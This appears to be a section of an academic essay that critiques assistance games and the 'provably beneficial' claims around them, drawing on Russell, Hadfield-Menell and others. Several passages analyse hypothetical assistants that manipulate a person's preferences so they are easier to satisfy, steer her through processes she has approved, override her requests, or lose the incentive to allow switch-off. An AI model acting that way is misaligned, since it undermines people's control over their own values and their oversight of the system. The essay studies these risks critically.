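An assistant that helps the woman think about emigrating may also decide which memoir she reads first. If θ is what she concludes after talking to it, the assistant again has a reason to lead her to the conclusion easiest to satisfy. Even an assistant without this motive would affect her conclusion. Railton notes that giving people the information they need may alter the interests one is trying to measure, much as reflecting on one's preferences does, and he calls for a "perturbation theory" to correct for this.

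Armstrong and Mindermann show that a small doubt about what counts as a real preference can be enough to justify manipulation. Suppose a rational woman's life is worth 10 if the assistant leaves her alone. The assistant could instead turn her into an obsessive collector of bottle caps. If that new enthusiasm were what she truly wanted, the result would be worth 1,000, and otherwise 2. An assistant that gives the first possibility a probability of only 1% expects

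0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 2 = 11.98

from changing her, which is more than 10. Calling θ "idealized" doesn't remove this incentive unless the prior also firmly excludes preferences that the assistant itself would have produced.

A designer could define the reward parameter θ as what the human would conclude if she reflected without the assistant. The assistant would then gain nothing by steering her, because its actions couldn't change θ. But her conclusions after talking with it would be weaker evidence about θ, and it would have to estimate what she would have concluded without it. This definition also makes θ depend on chance. If she would never have come across a dissident's memoir on her own, the assistant must serve the preferences she would have formed without reading it.

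### Procedures she accepts, and more than one θ

Yudkowsky's formula tries to address this kind of problem by requiring the AI to extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". The woman might accept conclusions she would reach after visiting both countries and talking to her sister, but not ones she would reach under hypnosis. Her θ is then the result of a process she has approved, which makes it less alien and excludes the crudest manipulation. But her views about how to reflect can be as unsettled as her views about where to live, and as easily affected by the wording of a question.

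It also matters how far the extrapolation goes. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and her extrapolated wishes "distance". It is short if she would readily accept those wishes once they were explained, medium if she would need extensive education and argument, and long if she would find them incomprehensible. He thinks a human friend should stop at a short distance and defer to her if she has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too unreliable at judging what others would want and too fond of running one another's lives. He does not extend this rule to a powerful AI, and denies that the AI would be helping her by granting a catastrophic wish because she insisted on it.

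If acceptable reflection can lead to several values of θ, the assistant could keep a set of admissible values instead of one. This differs from uncertainty about θ because several values in the set can be acceptable at once. For the woman with the memoirs, the set contains weights of 0.3 and 0.7. She loses 2 points by staying if judged at 0.3, and 2 by leaving if judged at 0.7. Suppose waiting a year to decide loses her half a point. If she settles on either weight during that year and chooses accordingly, that half point is her only loss. An assistant that minimizes the largest possible loss would then recommend waiting.

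Yudkowsky's proposal similarly says that the AI should leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, and should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI would have reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with cheesecake.

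When a decision can't wait, the set alone may not yield an answer. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests simulating many versions of a person, who start reflecting at different times and follow different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This would produce a decision, but the result depends on how many versions take each path, so the designer has to choose those numbers, just as Pettigrew's Aneri needed someone to choose the weights on her selves.

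The size of the set is also a choice. If the woman approves only one way of reflecting, the assistant has a single θ, which would have been different had she approved a slightly different way. If she approves many, few policies will be best under all of them, and the assistant may have little to recommend except delay. The off-switch theorem also has to hold for each admissible θ separately. Her veto could be an excellent guide to the values she would reach through one memoir but a poor guide to those she would reach through the other. Whether the assistant should wait for her would then depend on which values it uses.

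## What proponents have conceded and answered

The people who developed assistance games have written about most of these difficulties. The longest discussion is in Russell's (2019) *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers. In its ninth chapter, "Complications: Us", he asks whether humans really have preferences. He answers that they clearly do about the largest questions, since people would rather not go extinct or end up farmed by machines, but that "things become much murkier" once one asks how they want their own lives to go.

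### Not knowing what one likes

Russell illustrates ignorance of one's own preferences with the durian, a fruit he avoided tasting before publication so that he could honestly say he didn't know whether he would like it. Tasting it would settle the question. A Go player who can't tell which of two positions she prefers has a different problem, because she can't work out where they lead. Many choices involve both problems. A student choosing between becoming a librarian and a coal miner doesn't know how much she would mind coal dust, can't calculate how she would make the best of either career, and doesn't know how long the local mine will stay open.

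Russell treats choices between briefly described options as only indirect evidence of preferences, which he says properly concern whole future lives. He maintains that there is a fact about which life a person would prefer, given who she is now, even if she doesn't know it yet. On this view, her preferences (θ) are fixed and she is still learning them. Russell writes that her uncertainty "does not cause any particular problems" for provably beneficial AI. In support, he cites the assistive bandit paper, which he describes in an endnote as an initial paper on the subject.

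The bandit paper supports a weaker claim, since an assistant that mistook a learner for someone who already knew their own preferences usually did more harm than good. Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the paper, was more cautious in his 2021 interview on AXRP. He imagined someone from a society without tea or coffee, and said it would be "very bad" to assume she wanted whichever drink she chose.

Durian is also an easy case because tasting it, unlike becoming a parent, doesn't change what a person cares about most. Russell learned after writing the chapter that Paul had used the same fruit, and he mentions in an endnote Paul's dispute with Pettigrew about uncertainty over one's own preferences.

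Russell adds that the robot, Robbie, might know more about the tastes of the human, Harriet, than she does. For example, her genes might make it almost certain that she would hate durian. This weakens the case for deference. If Robbie is 95% sure she would hate it and her own guess is no better than a coin toss, the off-switch argument gives Robbie no reason to wait for her decision. Russell's Robbie would tactfully tell Harriet when an opinion of hers rests on prejudice or fear instead of experience, which is attractive behavior but doesn't follow from the off-switch theorem.

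### Mistakes and who corrects them

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that everyone falls short of rationality on a far larger scale than the losing chess move shows. A lifetime involves about twenty trillion choices of muscle movement. In a year, the most powerful computer that physics allows could list every possible sequence of English words only up to a length of eleven. People cope by acting within nested routines, so a writer finishing a sentence never considers burning down the house for the insurance. People also act on emotion. If Harriet slaps a stubborn ten-year-old, Robbie should usually attribute it to anger and poor self-control rather than a taste for cruelty.

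To address the problem of human mistakes, Russell proposed a research program in which scientists would learn enough about human thinking to reason backward from behavior to the underlying preferences, "to the extent that they exist". He was hopeful because people already do this with one another. But people can use their own minds to simulate someone else's, and he did not expect machines to be able to do this soon.

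On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell conceded the core of Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, that behavior alone can't separate a person's goals from her biases. Suppose a pattern of firing neurons reliably predicts what she will do next. The pattern might be her anticipation of ice cream, and so part of her goal, or it might trigger a tic she dislikes. He said observation can't tell these apart without some normative assumption, and called this a core challenge for alignment. He also expects that providing information about values will take time and effort, because people have to stop and think about what kind of person they want to be. Even the best assistant might therefore leave part of θ unlearned.

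Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors developed a method, inverse reward design, for cases where an engineer forgets to consider something. It treats the reward function she writes as evidence about what she wants, rather than as the goal itself. Suppose she designs a robot to reach pots of gold in a park with dirt paths and grass, and the robot later goes to Hawaii and meets lava. The park contained no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same there whatever value she had given lava. The robot infers that she probably never thought about it. If the robot maximized its average estimate of the reward, it might still drive across, since lava could as easily be good as bad. A risk-averse robot would go around. But Hadfield-Menell found that the designers had to specify what a risk-averse robot should fall back on, because it couldn't learn this from the reward function. The method also doesn't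 help if the engineer would have no view about lava even when asked, because she then has no preference for the robot to infer.

Russell has given two different answers about whether an assistant should refuse a request for a person's own good. In the 2020 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he said that a well-designed machine would protect human autonomy and might tell someone to tie her own shoelaces, as a parent would. When the interviewer called this image patronizing, Russell agreed that it was the wrong model, because people are supposed to be in charge of the machines, and said that no existing relationship offers a better one. In *Human Compatible*, machines advise people not to hand over all their skills, but people may overrule them. The machine in the interview is paternalistic, but the one in the book would let people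 hand over those skills even if doing so is a mistake.

### One person with two verdicts

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people can rank the same events differently in memory than in experience. In one experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water was one degree warmer. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a remembered experience mainly by its worst and last moments, and mostly neglect its duration.

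Suppose the discomfort is 8 per second in the colder water and 7 in the warmer. Total discomfort is then 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one, so people suffer less during the short trial. The average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the short trial and 7.5 for the long one, so people remember the long trial as less unpleasant.

Russell doesn't accept that the remembering self must be wrong. Harriet might prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five worth 10 each, although the total is lower. No mathematical law rules this out, and he notes that adding up rewards began as a mathematical convenience. If she prefers Pepsi to Coke, he thinks it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because a pleasure meter gave Coke a higher reading.

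This is a good defense of Harriet's authority over her own preferences, but the standard assistance game adds up rewards over time. If each second's reward depended only on the water at that second, the game could represent the popular choice only by giving the last 30 seconds a positive reward. The assistant would then conclude that Harriet would enjoy 30 seconds of that water by itself. Letting θ score whole histories avoids this absurd conclusion but makes θ much harder to learn.

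### Which preferences count when they change

Russell also separates preference learning, which he calls "update", from preference change, which in extreme cases might come from drugs or brain surgery. He sees two problems with change. The first is whether to count the preferences a person has when she decides or the ones she has afterward. Doctors face this question because people often revise their views about end-of-life care once they are seriously ill. The second is that it is hard to explain why anyone would rationally agree to change. If Harriet prefers A to B, an experience that made her prefer B would lead her to choose the option she now likes less.

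Russell's book supports different answers about which preferences should count when they change. In the main text, he writes that his three principles handle change "in a natural way", because they require machines to serve the current preferences of current humans. In an endnote, he imagines people in 2019 building machines that would enforce their preferences on the people of 2099. He compares this to a constitution that forbids amendments, and thinks the later people should be able to override it after suitable deliberation, since they have to live with the consequences. But he also tells the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song and survive, so he ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas for release. There, the earlier preferences should take priority. The later preferences come from deliberation in the first case and enchantment in the second,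 and a rule about "current" preferences doesn't capture that difference.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could mean judging each moment by the preferences a person has at that moment, or judging the whole future by today's preferences, and Bob's case counts against both.

### Preferences about how preferences change

Russell warns that a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He says it is impossible to forbid all influence, because any useful household robot is likely to affect what its owner wants. He therefore suggests that machines could learn people's meta-preferences, their views about which processes of preference change are acceptable. He specifies processes because wanting to have a particular preference often amounts to having it already. If Harriet wishes she wanted less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake but lacks the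 ability to act on that preference.

Acceptable ways for a person's preferences to change might include traveling, joining an intellectual community or spending time alone to think. Russell calls these processes "preference-neutral", because a person doesn't expect them to push her preferences in any particular direction. Neutrality isn't enough to make a process acceptable, since a blow to the head can also be neutral in this sense, and few people would expect it to improve their preferences.

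This proposal would supply the attitudes toward change that the DR-MDP leaves out. But neutrality depends on who makes the prediction. Suppose the woman who may emigrate is considering two trips, and thinks each is equally likely to raise her weight on freedom from 0.5 to 0.7 or lower it to 0.3, so she considers both neutral. The assistant has data on thousands of similar travelers and knows that the first trip raises the weight 90% of the time, while the second lowers it 90% of the time. Her expected weight is 0.66 after the first trip and 0.34 after the second. The assistant can therefore steer her by recommending one of the trips, using only processes she has approved. To prevent this, a designer could require the assistant to disclose its prediction or to judge neutrality by its own beliefs.

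*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book, leaves open which preference-shaping situations a robot should guide people toward, and suggests learning meta-preferences. Russell is only partly neutral on this question. He criticizes nudges for relying on a particular definition of a better life, but predicts that societies will want reforms to make people more altruistic and less envious. He asks whether machines should help, and advises "extreme caution". He also expects regulators to ban designs that consistently manipulate preferences, which would limit the assistant from outside the game.

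### From open problem to negative results

Three years later, in *If We Succeed*, Russell wrote that assistance games "can be generalized" to humans who do not know their own preferences, again citing the bandit. He listed the plasticity of preferences as an open problem and argued that it can't be dismissed as a rare complication, because newborns lack adult preferences and probably acquire many of them by absorbing preferences that would explain how the people around them behave. He repeated the warning that machines might gradually mold preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and compared this to propaganda that makes people comply with those in power.

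In the essay, Russell also asks whether a machine should help the human of 2022, the human of 2035 or some average of the two. An average may please neither. Suppose the 2022 self values three careers at 10, 0 and 6, and the 2035 self values them at 0, 10 and 6. The averages are 5, 5 and 6, so the machine would recommend the third career, which neither self puts first. Russell doesn't choose between these answers. He then assumes "for the sake of argument" that researchers can overcome all the obstacles he lists.

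Since then, Russell has helped show how serious some of them are. He and Anca Dragan, who both co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced assistance games, are also co-authors of Carroll and colleagues' paper on DR-MDPs, which argues against eight natural objectives. Russell also co-wrote the 2026 paper on online assistance games, which proves an impossibility result for preferences that respond to earlier rounds. That paper's positive results and the 2025 Minecraft study, another paper Russell co-wrote, still assume that the human knows θ.

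Hadfield-Menell has used preference change to answer another objection, the problem of fully updated deference. When his interviewer on AXRP raised it, he replied that an assistant need not run out of things to learn if a person's preferences can drift. In the earlier trip example, an assistant that was 99.96% sure of trip A needed six requests for B before it complied. If it allowed a 2% chance before each new request that her preference had switched, it would need only three. Allowing for drift therefore keeps the assistant responsive, but it still overrides her first two requests. The assistant also has to judge the rate of drift correctly, and if it can influence the drift, it again has an incentive to manipulate her.

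### Preferences that may not exist yet

Proponents have said least about constructed preferences. On Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell described a request for coffee as a small manifestation of an "overall preference structure" inside the person. The experiments on anchoring and preference reversals give reasons to doubt this assumption for unfamiliar choices and prices. *Human Compatible* comes closer to the problem when it says that preference update may make "weakly held and provisional" preferences more definite. But whatever makes an indefinite preference definite may also help determine what it is, in which case the change is more than a gain in self-knowledge.

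In the formal game, the assistant is uncertain about the objective because only the human knows it. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave a different reason in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible*. He wrote that machines will be uncertain "since we ourselves don't know what our objectives are". The two explanations agree if Shah's "know" means "be able to state". If people have no settled objective at all, nobody can give the assistant the information it lacks.

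Shah's technical work suggests a way to act under such uncertainty. *If We Succeed* cites a paper by Shah and colleagues for the result that a robot will generally avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. Russell adds that even a robot that knows nothing about human preferences will take actions that give people more options. This would suit someone who hasn't made up her mind. But Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP that Shah's method infers preferences by assuming people have already arranged the world to suit them. If a woman's family kept her out of school, her home may contain no books, and a robot that made this assumption could conclude that she doesn't want any.

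Russell's best answer may be that safety doesn't depend on getting every preference right. In a passage from his book that Gardels reprints, he says he wants machines that bring him the right pizza and don't accidentally destroy the human race. He argues that they could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without causing a catastrophe. Constructed preferences are mostly a problem for minor choices like the pizza, since almost everyone would reject extinction however the question was worded. But this answer doesn't cover an assistant that shapes many small preferences over a lifetime without any single choice being catastrophic.

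### Disagreements among proponents

Micah Carroll, who led the DR-MDP paper, has moved furthest from the original program. He also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which acknowledges that proponents themselves list preference change among their challenges but concludes that preferences are the wrong target. Russell still treats such change as a problem to solve within the preference-based approach.

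Proponents also disagree about what assistance games are for. Russell told 80,000 Hours that AI was heading in the wrong direction unless researchers "in some sense, rip out everything we know about AI" and start again. A year later on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described the games as primarily a tool for analysis. He expected practical benefits from building assistants this way, but said that doing so with existing technology would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because inference methods were too weak to track uncertainty about the goals of very advanced systems. He also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational optimizers in the limit, which is the kind of assistant that theorems about assistance games usually assume.

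### Whether "provably beneficial" was qualified

In 2019, Russell used "provably beneficial" mainly to describe a goal. In the last chapter of *Human Compatible*, he says that the initial results concern a "simplified and idealized" setting and that he believes they will survive in more realistic ones. His example is a self-driving car that backs up slightly at a four-way stop to let a human driver go first. This is a useful result about communication, but the driver already knows that she wants to cross. Later in the chapter, he asks readers to be optimistic and imagine that mathematics and practical applications have established the approach within a few years. In 2020, he told 80,000 Hours that many details of the three principles still had to be filled in.

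*If We Succeed* is less careful. Russell states a theorem that an assistant has nonnegative value to humans, subject to conditions on the assistant's prior. He then says that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a nonnegative incentive to let itself be switched off, but he places no condition on the human. The off-switch paper he cites shows that this incentive can be negative when the human makes mistakes, as a toddler in a self-driving car might. Russell has just said that the games can be generalized to irrational people and people who don't know their own preferences, so a reader could reasonably assume that the theorem covers them too.

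Russell qualified the claim in much of the surrounding discussion, but he kept the phrase "provably beneficial" without narrowing it. An accurate version would say that the assistant is provably beneficial to a person who acts on a fixed reward she knows, given a suitable prior. The 2026 paper on online games is a better example. Its title also uses the word "provably", but its theorems specify which benchmark the players approach, how the sequence of preferences arises and when no such guarantee is possible.

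The table sets out how proponents have answered each way in which people can depart from the idealized human.

| Failure | Objection | Reply | Form of the reply | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference error | People's choices don't always serve θ, and behavior alone can't show which ones are mistakes | Study how people think, and treat the rewards that engineers write as evidence | Research proposal, with an extension for written rewards and an admission that normative assumptions are necessary | Who decides what counts as a mistake, and when an assistant may refuse a request |
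| Preference learning | The human doesn't know θ either | An assistant can help her while she learns, as in the assistive bandit | Extension with theorems | How to help when nobody knows how she learns, and why an assistant that knows her tastes better should defer |
| Preference change | People have no single θ, and the assistant may alter it | Serve current preferences, and learn which processes of change people accept | Research proposal in 2019, admission in 2022, and later theorems that mostly show limits | Whose preferences count, and how to prevent steering through approved processes |
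| Constructed preference | No θ exists before the assistant asks | People have an underlying preference structure, and avoiding catastrophe requires only their broadest preferences | Assumption, with a brief admission that preferences may not always exist | What the assistant should maximize when its question helps create the answer |
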